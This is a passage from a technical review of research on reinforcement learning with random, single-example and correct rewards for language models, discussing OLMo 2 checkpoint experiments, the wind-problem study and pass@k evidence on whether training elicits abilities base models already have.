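Mao and colleagues recorded gains in only about 11% of 1,224 runs in an exploratory sweep over many settings. A handful of runs is therefore weak evidence of how often random rewards work. The researchers calculate that if none of eight runs succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 37% at the usual 95% confidence level. Performance with GRPO rose on one seed and fell on another, which shows that results vary but is too little data to estimate an average effect.

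Choosing the best run also reintroduces information about correct answers. If a researcher trains eight models with coin-toss rewards and keeps the one with the highest test score, the information comes from the test score used to choose the model. Mao and colleagues show that choosing among eight runs adds at most three bits of information. Even so little information can change the score a lot, since a single bit is enough to choose between an excellent model and a ruined one.

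### An experiment to separate the explanations

The three explanations are not equally convincing. As the bandit shows, clipping can steadily pull a model towards its existing habits, which would explain why Shao and colleagues saw consistent gains on a model with a useful coding habit. But models also improve without clipping, and nobody has shown that the pull is strong enough to produce the whole gain. Chen and colleagues make a good case that clipping isn't the only cause, but their own formula explains why training is steadier, not why scores rise. Oertell and colleagues' GRPO results suggest amplified noise, which can account for single runs that rise or fall sharply but doesn't explain why nearly all of one group's runs with clipping would rise.

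A test would need two models, one with a habit that improves its answers and one with a habit that worsens them. Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B would fit, because the first does better when it writes code and the second does worse. Researchers could train both with rewards decided by coin toss, with and without clipping, keeping the prompts and the number of updates the same.

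| Explanation | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping strengthens habits | Average score rises only with clipping | With clipping, code stays dominant or increases, and the score doesn't rise |
| Stronger models benefit | Average score rises with or without clipping | Result depends on starting accuracy, not on code |
| Amplified noise | Scores spread out, with little change on average | Scores spread out, with little change on average |

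The number of runs would matter as much as the design. If final scores had a standard deviation of 15 points between seeds, an average over 36 runs would still have a standard error of 2.5 points.

Researchers could reduce this noise by training the model twice with each sequence of coin tosses, using the same stored rollouts but swapping every zero and one the second time. The first updates in the two runs would be exact opposites, before any rescaling by the optimiser. If the model still tended to improve in both runs of a pair, chance alone would be an unlikely cause. Repeating the pairs without clipping would show how much of the improvement came from clipping.

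## Random rewards at successive stages of pre-training

Qwen models differ from Llama and OLMo models in design as well as in training data. Comparing checkpoints from one model's training removes the difference in design. Mao and colleagues compared 37 checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, from early pre-training to the end of mid-training. They trained each checkpoint with correct rewards and, separately, with coin-toss rewards.

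Few models allow such an experiment. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes OLMo 2, which was released with its training data, code, logs and thousands of intermediate checkpoints. Outsiders can therefore look up what data the model was trained on between one checkpoint and the next. Mid-training of the 7B model used 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics. Much of the mathematics was synthetic school arithmetic, including 7,924 examples made by changing the numbers in GSM8K training problems. The model's score on GSM8K rose from 24.1% to 67.5% during mid-training.

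### Three stages

Mao and colleagues generated 1,000 arithmetic word problems from templates and kept 200 for testing. Each run took 500 steps, with four rollouts for one problem at each step. They ran correct rewards four times per checkpoint and coin-toss rewards eight times. Three checkpoints illustrate the pattern they found:

| Checkpoint | Score before | Mean gain, correct rewards | Mean gain, coin toss | Final scores, coin toss |
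|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early pre-training, 34 billion tokens | 0.5% | +0.4 | +0.5 | 0–2.0% |
| End of pre-training, 3,896 billion tokens | 2.5% | +79.5 | +4.3 | 2.0–13.0% |
| Mid-training, after 5 billion more tokens | 13.5% | +85.9 | +26.8 | 2.5–77.5% |

They call the three stages dormant, receptive and autodidactic, or self-taught.

The evidence for the change from the first stage to the second is good. No run with correct rewards ended above 8.5% at checkpoints up to 462 billion tokens. From 839 billion tokens on, at least one run in four reached 50% at every checkpoint but one.

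Results at the third stage are much less regular. The mid-training checkpoint in the table had the largest mean gain from coin-toss rewards of the 12 tested, at 26.8 points. The lowest was a loss of 11.8 points, and only three checkpoints gained more than 10 points. The 96 coin-toss runs from mid-training checkpoints gained 3.7 points on average, compared with 1.3 points for the 200 runs from pre-training checkpoints.

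Mid-training mainly widened the spread of results. Of the 96 runs, 22 gained more than ten points, but 27 ended at 5% or below. Fifteen ended at 50% or higher, which none of the 200 earlier runs did.

High scores often didn't last, either. In a smaller experiment, the researchers gave an early mid-training checkpoint correct rewards for 50 steps, then coin-toss rewards for the remaining 450. Three of five runs finished between 54% and 90.5%. The other two scored 78.5% and 90.5% after 100 steps, then fell to 1.0% and 3.0%. Coin-toss rewards evidently don't reliably push this model towards right answers.

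### Equal scores, unequal prospects

The two checkpoints that both started at 3.5%, but reached 8.5% and 55% at best under correct rewards, come from 462 and 839 billion tokens of pre-training. Mao and colleagues write reachability, the measure meant to separate them, as

Reach(θ, B) = sup over A of E[J(A(θ, B, U))]

Here θ is the starting checkpoint, B is the training budget, and A is a training method from a list fixed in advance. U represents the random draws during training, and J is the score of the resulting model. E is the average over the draws, and "sup" is the highest average that any method on the list can approach. The possible improvement is Reach(θ, B) − J(θ).

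To study what a model can do without being told the answers, the researchers consider only methods that never use them. Coin-toss training, which assigns rewards at random, is one such method, so its average gain is a lower bound on how much these methods can improve the model. The bound is uninformative where the average gain is negative, as it was at four of the 12 mid-training checkpoints, because leaving the model unchanged would have done better.

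By this definition, the two checkpoints' average final scores matter, not their best runs. The averages were 5.3% for the earlier checkpoint and 31.1% for the later one, still a large difference. The later checkpoint did better in all four pairs of runs, but with so few pairs the significance test could not have given a p-value below 0.125.

Checkpoints with equal scores before training may also differ in ability. The 3.5% score comes from always taking the most probable next token. Suppose the right answer to a problem appears in 40% of samples and a particular wrong answer in 45%. The model may well fail that problem on the test, yet a group of four rollouts has an 87% chance of containing a success to reinforce. Measuring pass@k beforehand might have revealed a difference between the two checkpoints. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) reports training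 checkpoints of a small model with correct rewards and finding that those with higher pass@k before training generally had higher pass@k afterwards.

### Two checkpoints and the same rollouts

Mao and colleagues trained the last pre-training checkpoint and the first mid-training checkpoint on the same two sets of stored rollouts and coin-toss rewards. The mid-training checkpoint gained more on average from either set. The table also shows the gains under a second method of reading the answers.

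| Rollouts from | Checkpoint in training | Mean gain | Best final score | Mean gain with another answer extractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Pre-training | +0.6 | 9.5% | −12.7 |
| Pre-training | Mid-training | +4.5 | 80.0% | +23.9 |
| Mid-training | Pre-training | +2.9 | 14.0% | −20.3 |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | +13.7 | 57.0% | +24.8 |

The best scores make the contrast look larger than it is. The best score tends to rise with the number of runs, so it doesn't depend on the checkpoint alone. The mean estimates the score to expect from a single run. In the group that included the 80.0% run, the median final score was 11.5%, two points below the starting score.

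Even the difference in means is uncertain. Of six comparisons planned in advance, only one remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. It showed that the mid-training checkpoint's score changed more, up or down, than the other checkpoint's when both were trained on the pre-training rollouts. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence that mid-training makes random rewards beneficial than that it makes a model easier to change.

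The last column of the table shows the results of a check on the marking. Base models often answer a question, then invent and answer another, and the marking program may take a number from the invented question. When the researchers cut the text off at the next "Question:", the pre-training checkpoint's score before reinforcement learning rose from 2.5% to 41.5%, well above the mid-training checkpoint's, which rose only from 13.5% to 14.5%.

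Under the new marking, the checkpoints differ even more in how they respond to training. But after training with coin-toss rewards, the mid-training checkpoint averaged 38% to 39%, still slightly below the earlier checkpoint's starting score. The new starting score also suggests that about half of the 79.5-point gain from correct rewards at the end of pre-training may come from stopping after the answer. The researchers did not validate the cut-off rule, so these figures are rough.

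Random rewards did not teach the models the format that the prompt asked for. Of the 15 runs that ended at 50% or higher under the more lenient grading program, none reached 50% when the answer had to be on the requested line, and 11 scored zero. The models gave correct answers in a different format, which the lenient program could read.

### Prompts without a problem

If random rewards bring out something the model already has, the training prompts may only need to indicate the task. Mao and colleagues tested this on the last mid-training checkpoint, which started at 20.5%. They kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem but replaced the problem with other material. In one condition, they replaced the instruction as well.

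| Training prompts | Runs | Mean final score | Best | Gained over 10 points | Ended at 5% or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and arithmetic problem | 32 | 14.0% | 78.0% | 3 | 15 |
| Instruction and problem with shuffled words | 16 | 15.6% | 55.5% | 2 | 6 |
| Instruction and unrelated exam question | 16 | 23.3% | 86.5% | 2 | 1 |
| Instruction and random tokens | 32 | 17.5% | 68.5% | 4 | 8 |
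| Random tokens only | 32 | 20.4% | 23.0% | 0 | 0 |

With the instruction and random tokens, the best run's score rose from 20.5% to 68.5%, although no prompt contained a problem to solve. Without the instruction, scores stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

A likely reason is that the instruction makes the model write something like a mathematical solution, so the random updates change how it does mathematics. The average update is zero for any prompt, but the prompt affects which of the model's behaviours the updates change. Training on prompts made only of random tokens changed the model's parameters by a similar amount but had little effect on arithmetic.

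Large score changes, both up and down, were more common with the instruction. Half of the 32 runs with it moved by more than ten points, compared with none of the runs without it, a difference far too large to be chance. Four runs with the instruction gained more than ten points and none without it did, but that difference could be chance, and the average score with the instruction fell by three points. The prompts without the instruction also excluded digits and words such as "solve" and "answer", so the instruction may not be the only cause of the larger changes.

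Two other base models behaved similarly. Qwen2.5-7B runs with the instruction ended between 0% and 91.5%, with a mean gain of 6.6 points, while runs without it stayed between 43% and 51%. One of eight Llama 3.1 8B runs with the instruction rose from 25.5% to 64.0%, but three ended at 5% or below, and the mean fell by 8.9 points. With eight runs per condition, neither model's results were statistically significant after correction.

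### What choosing the best run adds

Mao and colleagues compare two imaginary training runs to prove that coin-toss rewards carry no information about the right answers. The runs have different answer keys, but they start from the same model and share every random draw, so they produce the same rollouts. The same coin tosses then give those rollouts the same rewards, so both models receive the same update, and this repeats at every step. The trained models are therefore identical, so neither can have learned anything from its answer key.

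The proof no longer covers a run once someone has picked it by its test score. Choosing among N runs can add at most log₂ N bits of information, which is three bits for eight runs and five for 32. Choosing the best of five test points in each of eight runs would make 40 candidates and raise the limit to about 5.3 bits. The limit doesn't count what the researchers had learned earlier, when they used scored trial runs to choose the learning rate and another setting.

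With the instruction and random tokens, choosing the best of 32 runs turns an average loss of three points into a gain of 48.

But the five bits supplied by choosing the best of 32 runs are far too few to teach a model arithmetic. Choosing helps only if one of the runs has already produced a good model, and with random tokens alone the best of 32 reached only 23.0%. The best runs are therefore good evidence for elicitation, because they show that a short series of uninformed updates can greatly improve the checkpoint. But a user who trained the model only once would probably be disappointed, so these runs are poor evidence that random rewards improve a model.

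### Other tasks and other models

The stages depend on the task as well as the model. In one test, Mao and colleagues gave OLMo 2 a list of facts about invented people and asked, for example, where someone's teacher lives. After 462 billion tokens of pre-training, correct rewards raised its score on this test from 3% to about 97% but barely improved its arithmetic.

On this lookup test, coin-toss rewards lowered the average score at all four mid-training checkpoints tested, by between 7 and 37 points, though the best run still reached about 80% at three of them. On Python programming problems, the best coin-toss run reached 19%, but the average gain never exceeded 2.4 points. The researchers see a similar overall trend on both tasks, which holds for the best runs but not for the averages.

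Results from other models give partial support:

| Checkpoint | Score before | Final scores, correct rewards | Mean final score, coin toss | Best, coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B, latest tested | 3.0% | 54.0% and 78.0% | 4.7% | 7.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B, end of pre-training | 15.5% | 93.5% and 90.5% | 8.3% | 15.0% |
| Olmo 3 7B, early mid-training | 18.0% | 27.0% and 97.0% | 14.1% | 35.5% |
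| Olmo 3 7B, late mid-training | 30.0% | 100% and 100% | 47.7% | 90.0% |

In both models, correct rewards did not work at the earliest checkpoint tested but began to work at a later one. SmolLM2 never reached the third stage, and Olmo 3 reached it only late in mid-training, when four of eight runs with coin-toss rewards gained more than ten points.

*Olmo 3* reports no improvement under random rewards, but its developers used different training prompts and tests harder than template arithmetic, so its result is compatible with these gains.

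### New problems of a familiar kind

The gains on freshly generated word problems seem to contradict *Reasoning or Memorization?*, which found no reliable gain from random rewards on the freshly generated expressions in RandomCalculation. A model can't have memorized the answers to either set, but the two types of problem differ in how familiar they are.

A typical word problem in OLMo 2's test is to work out how much change someone gets after buying three pages at $8 each. The mid-training data contained billions of tokens of similar problems. A ten-step RandomCalculation expression is much less like an ordinary school exercise. Without a chat template, Qwen2.5 models did best on three-step expressions and got worse as the expressions grew longer. Random rewards may therefore work only on types of problem that the model has trained on, even if it has never seen the particular problems.

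OLMo 2's results on harder mathematics fit this explanation. Shao and colleagues found that spurious rewards left its MATH-500 score roughly flat, and Yan and colleagues found that its accuracy on six benchmarks stayed low after training with incorrect rewards. The same model can respond to random rewards on school arithmetic but not on competition problems.

The type of training data also seems to affect when correct rewards start to work. Bansal and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model from scratch on the data mixture made for OLMo 2's mid-training, a fifth of which is mathematics. After the model had trained on four billion tokens, reinforcement learning with correct rewards raised its GSM8K score from about 2% to 18%. OLMo 2 7B, which was trained mostly on web pages, needed more than 462 billion tokens before correct rewards helped much with arithmetic.

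The comparison is loose, since the two teams used different tests and training budgets. Bansal and colleagues also report that some runs on their earliest checkpoints failed to improve, and they left those runs out of the main result. Within their own experiment, though, adding ten billion tokens rich in mathematics increased the later gain from reinforcement learning on MATH, while making the model four times as large did not increase it much. But more preparation doesn't always mean a larger gain. A 2025 paper, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, found the largest gains when pre-training had covered the harder problems only in part.

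During mid-training, OLMo 2's developers changed the data and also lowered the learning rate steadily to zero, which could itself affect how the model responds to later training. Because the data and code are public, researchers could repeat the stage with the same learning-rate schedule but without the school arithmetic. If random rewards then no longer produced high-scoring runs on word problems, the earlier high-scoring runs probably depended on practice with that type of problem.

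## Training on a single example

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B repeatedly on one mathematics problem. Unlike coin-toss rewards, the rewards here depended on whether the answer was correct. The model then did about as well on MATH-500 as it did after training on 1,209 problems. One problem can hardly teach a model algebra, geometry and number theory, so the result looks like strong evidence for elicitation.

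### The wind problem

Wang and colleagues drew the 1,209 problems at random from DeepScaleR and trained the model on all of them for 500 steps. They recorded its success rate on each problem in every pass through the data, then ranked the problems by how much that rate varied. Choosing an example this way takes a full training run with 1,209 labels, and they don't present it as a way to save computation.

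The top-ranked problem is about wind on a sail. The pressure P is proportional to the sail's area A times the cube of the wind's speed V, so P = kAV³. At 8 miles per hour, the pressure on 2 square feet is 4 pounds, and the task is to find the speed at which the pressure on 4 square feet is 32 pounds. The first case gives k = 4 ÷ (2 × 8³) = 1/256. The second then gives V³ = 2,048, so V is about 12.70 miles per hour.

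The label, 12.8, is slightly wrong. The base model usually reaches V³ = 2,048 and makes mistakes only in taking the cube root. In 128 samples, 57.8% of its answers were 12.7 or 12.70, and 6.3% were 12.8. If the checker accepted only the label, training began by penalising the more accurate answer and rewarding one that was about a ninth as common.

The researchers filled each batch with 128 copies of the problem and sampled eight rollouts per copy, for 1,024 attempts per step. With a success rate of 6.3%, about 40% of the groups of eight would contain at least one success, so the model had plenty to learn from.

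### Scores from one example and from 1,209

The best single example was a geometry problem about a circle through three given points, which ranked 13th. Training on it raised the MATH-500 score from 36.0% to 73.6%, and the average over six mathematics tests from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on all 1,209 problems gave 73.6% and 35.9%.

The wind problem did almost as well on this model, and the researchers also tried it on others:

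| Model | Six-test average before | After the wind problem | After 1,209 problems | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6% | 35.0% | 35.9% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4% | 40.2% | 42.8% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0% | 15.0% | 22.0% | 65% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 17.5% | 19.0% | 19.8% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 37.4% | 44.3% | 49.1% | 59% |

On MATH-500 alone, the 7B model rose from 51.0% to 79.2%, slightly above the 78.6% it reached with the full set. Llama rose from 40.8% to 45.8%. Llama's average improved so little with either kind of training that it is weak evidence about how many examples a model needs. Nearly all the Llama runs also started to get worse before step 200.

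The choice of example mattered less than the ranking suggests. Wang and colleagues trained the smaller mathematics model separately on each of 14 problems, and 12 of them raised its MATH-500 score by at least 28 points. The other two, one with a wrong label and one that was too hard, almost never earned the model a reward but still raised its score by 18 and 9 points, respectively.

The comparison with the base model somewhat favours the trained models. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 20 steps and reported the one with the best average on the same six tests. The saved checkpoints also use a higher numerical precision than the downloaded model. That difference alone raises the untrained model's score from 36.0% to 39.6% on MATH-500, and its six-test average from 17.6% to 19.6%. The comparison between training on one example and on 1,209 is fairer, since both runs had these advantages.

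### Improvement after the problem is mastered

The model's success rate on its one training problem approached 100% before step 100, but its test scores kept rising. The average across the six tests rose another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540 with the wind problem, and 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000 with the circle problem.

This is odd, because GRPO makes no update when every rollout in a group is right. Wang and colleagues attribute it to an entropy bonus, a term in the training objective that keeps the answers varied, so the model still makes occasional mistakes. At a success rate of 99.5%, about five of the 128 groups in each step would contain a failure. A single failure among seven successes gets a large negative advantage, which pushes the model strongly away from that response.

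The researchers conjecture that the mastered problem limits exploration. The bonus encourages the model to try new ways of answering, and the reward penalises those that make it fail a problem it could already solve. The results fit this conjecture. Without the bonus, scores improved little after about step 150. Adding it raised the average score by 2.3 points, and sampling at a higher temperature added another 0.8.

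The model's answers to the wind problem it was trained on became incoherent only after 1,400 steps, or more than 1.4 million attempts. At step 1,860, it surrounded a correct calculation with long stretches of meaningless text in several languages. Yet it scored 74% on MATH-500, where its solutions still read normally.

The training objective may explain the gibberish. The checker grades only the final answer, and the entropy bonus favours unpredictable text, so the model isn't penalised for adding nonsense around a correct calculation. It is harder to explain why the test answers stayed normal, but the high test score can't depend on the model still writing good solutions to the wind problem.

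### Gains in other branches and on science questions

MATH-500 covers seven branches of mathematics. Training on the circle problem raised the score in algebra from 37.1% to 89.5% and in number theory from 24.2% to 83.9%. The score in geometry, the problem's own branch, rose only from 39.0% to 63.4%. Only intermediate algebra gained less.

If the model had learned a skill from its example, it should have improved most on similar problems. Four of the 14 examples came from number theory, which allows a rough check. After training on one of these four, the model's number-theory score was on average 2.0 points above its overall MATH-500 score. After training on one of eight examples from other branches, leaving out the two that almost never earned a reward, it was on average 4.1 points above. The test has only 62 number-theory problems, so the difference means little, but there is no sign that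 number-theory examples helped most with number theory.

The model might instead have learned something useful in every branch of mathematics, such as finishing a calculation and stating the answer. But the base model already does this on many problems, so training it to do so more often would count as elicitation.

The cube root was the only step of the wind problem that the base model often got wrong. Wang and colleagues trained the model on that step alone, with the prompt "Calculate ∛2048". It reached 65.4% on MATH-500, compared with 72.8% after training on the whole problem. If the gain had come from learning to calculate the cube root, the short prompt should have worked about as well. The researchers suspect that a longer problem lets the model vary its reasoning more.

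They also tested the model on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions for school students. After training on the circle problem, its score rose from 48.0% to 55.8% on the easier questions and from 30.2% to 33.4% on the harder ones. Training on all 1,209 problems instead lowered both scores, to 42.2% and 29.9%.

A geometry problem contains no facts about plants or magnets, so the model must have already learned any science it used. Training on the problem may have improved its reasoning from those facts, or may just have made it more likely to answer with one of the options. Rescoring the same answers with a more lenient extractor would help distinguish these explanations.

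### Changing the reward and the label

Wang and colleagues switched off parts of the training and changed the wind problem's label. The table gives the best MATH-500 score of any saved checkpoint.

| Training on the wind problem | MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Normal training, label 12.8 | 74.8% |
| Label 12.7 | 73.4% |
| Reward only, no entropy bonus | 71.8% |
| Absurdly large number as the label | 64.4% |
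| Entropy bonus only, no reward | 63.4% |
| Label 4 | 57.0% |
| No reward and no bonus | 39.8% |

The reward alone produces most of the gain. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks a network's parameters, made no meaningful difference. The researchers take this as evidence that the gain does not come from grokking, which depends heavily on such regularisation. In grokking, a network memorises its training data and only much later starts to do well on new data.

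The entropy bonus alone raised the score to 63.4% within 20 steps, but with further training the output became random text and the score fell to zero. Ten steps of the bonus also raised Llama's six-test average from 17.5% to 19.5%, more than training on the wind problem with a reward did. So Llama's small gain from one example is not evidence that it learned anything from the problem.

Results with different labels show that the reward still matters. The model never produced the absurd number, so every reward was zero and the model did about as well as with the bonus alone. It sometimes answered 4, so using 4 as the label reinforced a bad calculation. Compared with the absurd label, scores were about ten points higher with a nearly correct label and about seven points lower with the label 4.

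### What format repair leaves over

To find out how much of the gain came from format, Wang and colleagues also trained the model with a format reward. In a separate test without training, they put the wind problem and a solution the model had written into the prompt.

| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH-500 | Six-test average |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| Wind problem in the prompt | 59.0% | 25.5% |
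| Wind problem, format reward | 65.4% | 29.2% |
| Wind problem, correctness reward | 72.8% | 35.0% |
| 1,209 problems, correctness reward | 73.6% | 35.9% |

The format reward reproduces 29.4 of the 36.8 points gained on MATH-500 (80%) and two thirds of the gain on the six-test average. The correctness reward accounts for the remaining 7.4 points on MATH-500 and 5.8 points on the average.

But "format repair" is a misleading name for the larger part. The researchers had another model, QwQ-32B, check whether each MATH-500 output contained the correct answer anywhere, even outside a box. Before training, it found correct answers in 35.8% of the outputs, almost the same as the 36.0% that the marking program accepted. So when the base model was marked wrong, it had usually failed to reach the correct answer, rather than written it in the wrong place. About 40% of its outputs ended in repetition.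 The format reward probably helped mainly by getting the model to finish, which is closer to elicitation than to a correction of the marking.

The larger model needed even less training. With the wind problem in its prompt, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 75.4% on MATH-500 and 37.4% on average, compared with 79.2% and 40.2% after training on that problem. The prompt alone recovered more than four fifths of the gain. With four standard examples from Qwen's evaluation code in the prompt instead, the model scored only 59.2% on MATH-500, so a researcher who had tried just those would have greatly underestimated the base model's ability.

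### Where one example is enough

*Mirage or Method?* tested whether training on one example, like training on random rewards, works only when the base model is already good at the task. The paper calls this prior ability model-task alignment and measures it by pass@k, so a model with a low single-attempt score can still count as strong.

The researchers trained both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on mathematics problems to test mathematics, and on puzzles from the SynLogic collection to test logic. Training used DAPO and lasted 300 steps. The single examples in the table are those they chose with the ranking method of Wang and colleagues. The runs with random rewards used the full training set.

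| Model and test | Alignment | Before | One example | Random rewards | Full set, correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | Strong | 40.8% | 65.2% | 57.5% | 71.0% |
| Qwen, Operation puzzles | Strong | 27.2% | 69.2% | 53.6% | 82.4% |
| Qwen, Counterfactual puzzles | Strong | 17.2% | 38.4% | 30.8% | 79.6% |
| Qwen, SynLogic | Weak | 1.5% | 0.8% | 10.2% | 42.6% |
| Llama, Operation puzzles | Strong | 60.4% | 69.2% | 69.2% | 76.0% |
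| Llama, MATH-500 | Weak | 32.5% | 30.3% | 26.8% | 38.6% |
| Llama, SynLogic | Weak | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 21.0% |

The contrast is clearest on SynLogic, where training on the full set improved both models substantially but training on one example improved neither. Llama's results on MATH-500 are weaker evidence, since even the full set added only six points. The pattern also has exceptions. For example, random rewards raised Qwen's SynLogic score by almost nine points despite weak alignment.

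Training only on penalised answers produced the same divide. It raised Qwen's score to 68.7% on MATH-500 but left it at 1.5% on SynLogic.

One of the gains in the table is hard to explain. Qwen never solved the logic puzzle chosen as its single example, so its rewards stayed at zero, and its entropy and answer length hardly changed in training. Yet its score on Operation puzzles rose by 42 points. A reward that is always zero can't have caused this, so a difference in how the researchers tested or trained the model may have contributed. Training on a randomly chosen puzzle also raised the score, to 60.4%, but this doesn't help explain the result because there is no record of how often the model solved that puzzle.

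To give the models something to learn from, the researchers also trained them on two easier puzzles. Qwen initially solved one, sorting words by an altered alphabet, in 5 of 16 attempts, and the other, checking a bracket sequence, in 1 of 16. Both models soon mastered these puzzles and improved on others of the same type, but not on different types. This narrow gain, unlike the broad gains in mathematics, is what one would expect if a model had learned a skill from its example, or at least sharpened one.

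### Experiments with few examples in 2026

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) changed what a Llama model had trained on before reinforcement learning, to test whether earlier training determines if a few examples are enough.

The experiments began with eight randomly sampled problems per model, of varied difficulty, that the model could solve at least once in 16 attempts. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took about 300 steps to master its eight problems and gained 29.7 points on MATH-500 in that time. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct mastered its set in 55 steps and gained 10.8 points. According to a language model used as a judge, Llama's reasoning often didn't support its correct answers, which suggests that it had memorised the answers.

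The researchers then trained the base version of that Llama on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and fine-tuned it on worked solutions to 43,500 problems. Reinforcement learning on eight problems then improved the model substantially. It didn't help when the fine-tuning data left out the reasoning and kept only the final solutions, and it helped modestly when the data included the reasoning but the model hadn't trained on the extra mathematical text. A Llama model can therefore acquire Qwen's unusual ability to improve from a few examples, but it has to learn a great deal by imitation first.

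Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *One Sample to Rule Them All*, report that one example can also improve a model in other sciences. They had language models write a problem that combines biology, chemistry and physics. The task is to calculate how many photons of violet light would break all the hydrogen bonds in a short piece of DNA. Training on this problem alone raised Qwen2.5-7B's average over eight groups of subjects from 6.4% to 30.8%, while training on a selected set of more than a thousand mathematics problems raised it to 25.0%.

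This problem's label is 2, which is slightly wrong, like the label for the wind problem. The answer should be 3, because breaking the DNA's 30 hydrogen bonds takes 600 kilojoules per mole, and two photons supply only about 598.5 by the problem's figures.

The base model's starting scores of 5.1% in biology and 0.0% in general science raise a bigger doubt. Several of the tests are multiple-choice, so random guessing would do better, and the marking program probably couldn't parse many of the model's answers. Putting a single pre-algebra example in the prompt raised the biology score to 40.3% without training, while training on the DNA problem raised it to 54.2%. Most of the gain in biology was therefore possible without a biology example or reinforcement learning.

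Other results are less favourable to training on one example. *Resource-Efficient Reinforcement for Reasoning Large Language Models via Dynamic One-Shot Policy Refinement* (2026) reports that one-shot training raised a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on mathematics tests from 37.8% to 43.5%. Ordinary GRPO raised it to 49.6%, about twice the gain.

Distillation may help explain how a single problem can have such broad effects. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) had a small model write its own answers while a better-trained teacher model supplied its own probabilities for each next token. After 300 steps of training on one mathematics problem, the small model averaged 68.5% on three tests, compared with 69.8% when it trained on about 17,000 problems. Training worked equally well with a problem the small model never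 solved and with one it always solved.

Fu and colleagues grouped the points in the text where the teacher gave guidance into 200 clusters. Answers to one problem covered 71.5% of the clusters that training on the full set covered, and answers to 16 varied problems covered 98.9%. Templates with no problem in them worked nearly as well as real problems. A problem's content therefore mattered little as long as the prompt got the model to reason.

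The teacher's probabilities carry far more information than a mark of right or wrong, so the same explanation may not fully apply to RLVR. When the researchers compared the two methods on one problem, the RLVR reward stopped providing information once nearly every rollout was right, and distillation gained more than twice as much over 1,000 steps. *What Matters in On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) also found that distillation on one example stayed stable for 2,000 steps. The wind problem may still work partly as a prompt that starts the model reasoning, while its label keeps that reasoning from going wrong.

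## Whether the base model already had the solutions

If training on a single problem raises scores across mathematics, the model could probably already solve many other problems some of the time. Researchers can check this by giving the base model many attempts at each problem and seeing whether any are correct. In 2024, the DeepSeekMath researchers found that GRPO raised accuracy without raising pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues tested many more models and tasks in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They found that with enough attempts, base models solved about as many problems as the models trained from them, and often more.

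### Results with more attempts

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues mostly used models from the SimpleRL-Zoo project, which had trained Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. They gave each trained model and its base model the same prompt, without worked examples, and allowed answers of up to 16,384 tokens. They drew 1,024 samples per problem on AIME 2024 and AMC, and usually 128 on the larger tests.

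The trained models scored higher with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when the number of attempts, k, reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32B base model was about nine points ahead at k = 128. Two stronger trained models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, began nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on AIME 2024 but also fell behind as k increased.

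Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, report scores at increasing values of k for their own RLVR run on Qwen2.5-7B. On AIME 2024, the base and trained models were level at k = 32, and the base model scored higher after that. On MATH-500, the base model was 0.9 points behind at k = 64 but 1.7 points ahead at k = 256. On AIME 2025, the base model did not catch up until k = 256.

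Yue and colleagues also found this pattern outside text-only mathematics. They tested two models trained on programming problems, with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, and a vision model trained on geometry problems with diagrams. In each case the original model solved more problems than the trained one when k was large.

However, the researchers' own training runs show a less consistent pattern. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with each of six algorithms on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH, then tested the resulting models on another 821 Omni-MATH problems and on MATH-500. The table shows results for four of the six algorithms, including a longer run of GRPO.

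| Model | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |
| RLOO | 28.1% | 69.2% | 75.0% | 97.4% |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0% | 69.7% | 75.4% | 96.8% |
| DAPO | 26.5% | 67.0% | 75.6% | 96.4% |

With 256 attempts, three of the six algorithms slightly beat the base model on Omni-MATH, and all six beat it on MATH-500, by one to six problems. These results suggest that the base and trained models are level after short training, rather than that the base model wins. As GRPO training continued from step 150 to step 450, its single-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but its pass@256 on the test problems fell to 5.2 points below the base model's, or about 43 of the 821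 problems.

### The argument for elicitation

Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model sets the limits of what the trained model can reason out. Their argument needs four premises:

1. A model is able to solve a problem if one of k samples is right, where k is large but affordable.
2. The right answers come from sound reasoning and not from luck.
3. At large k, base models solve at least as many problems as trained models.
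4. The trained model's solutions are ones that the base model would also write.

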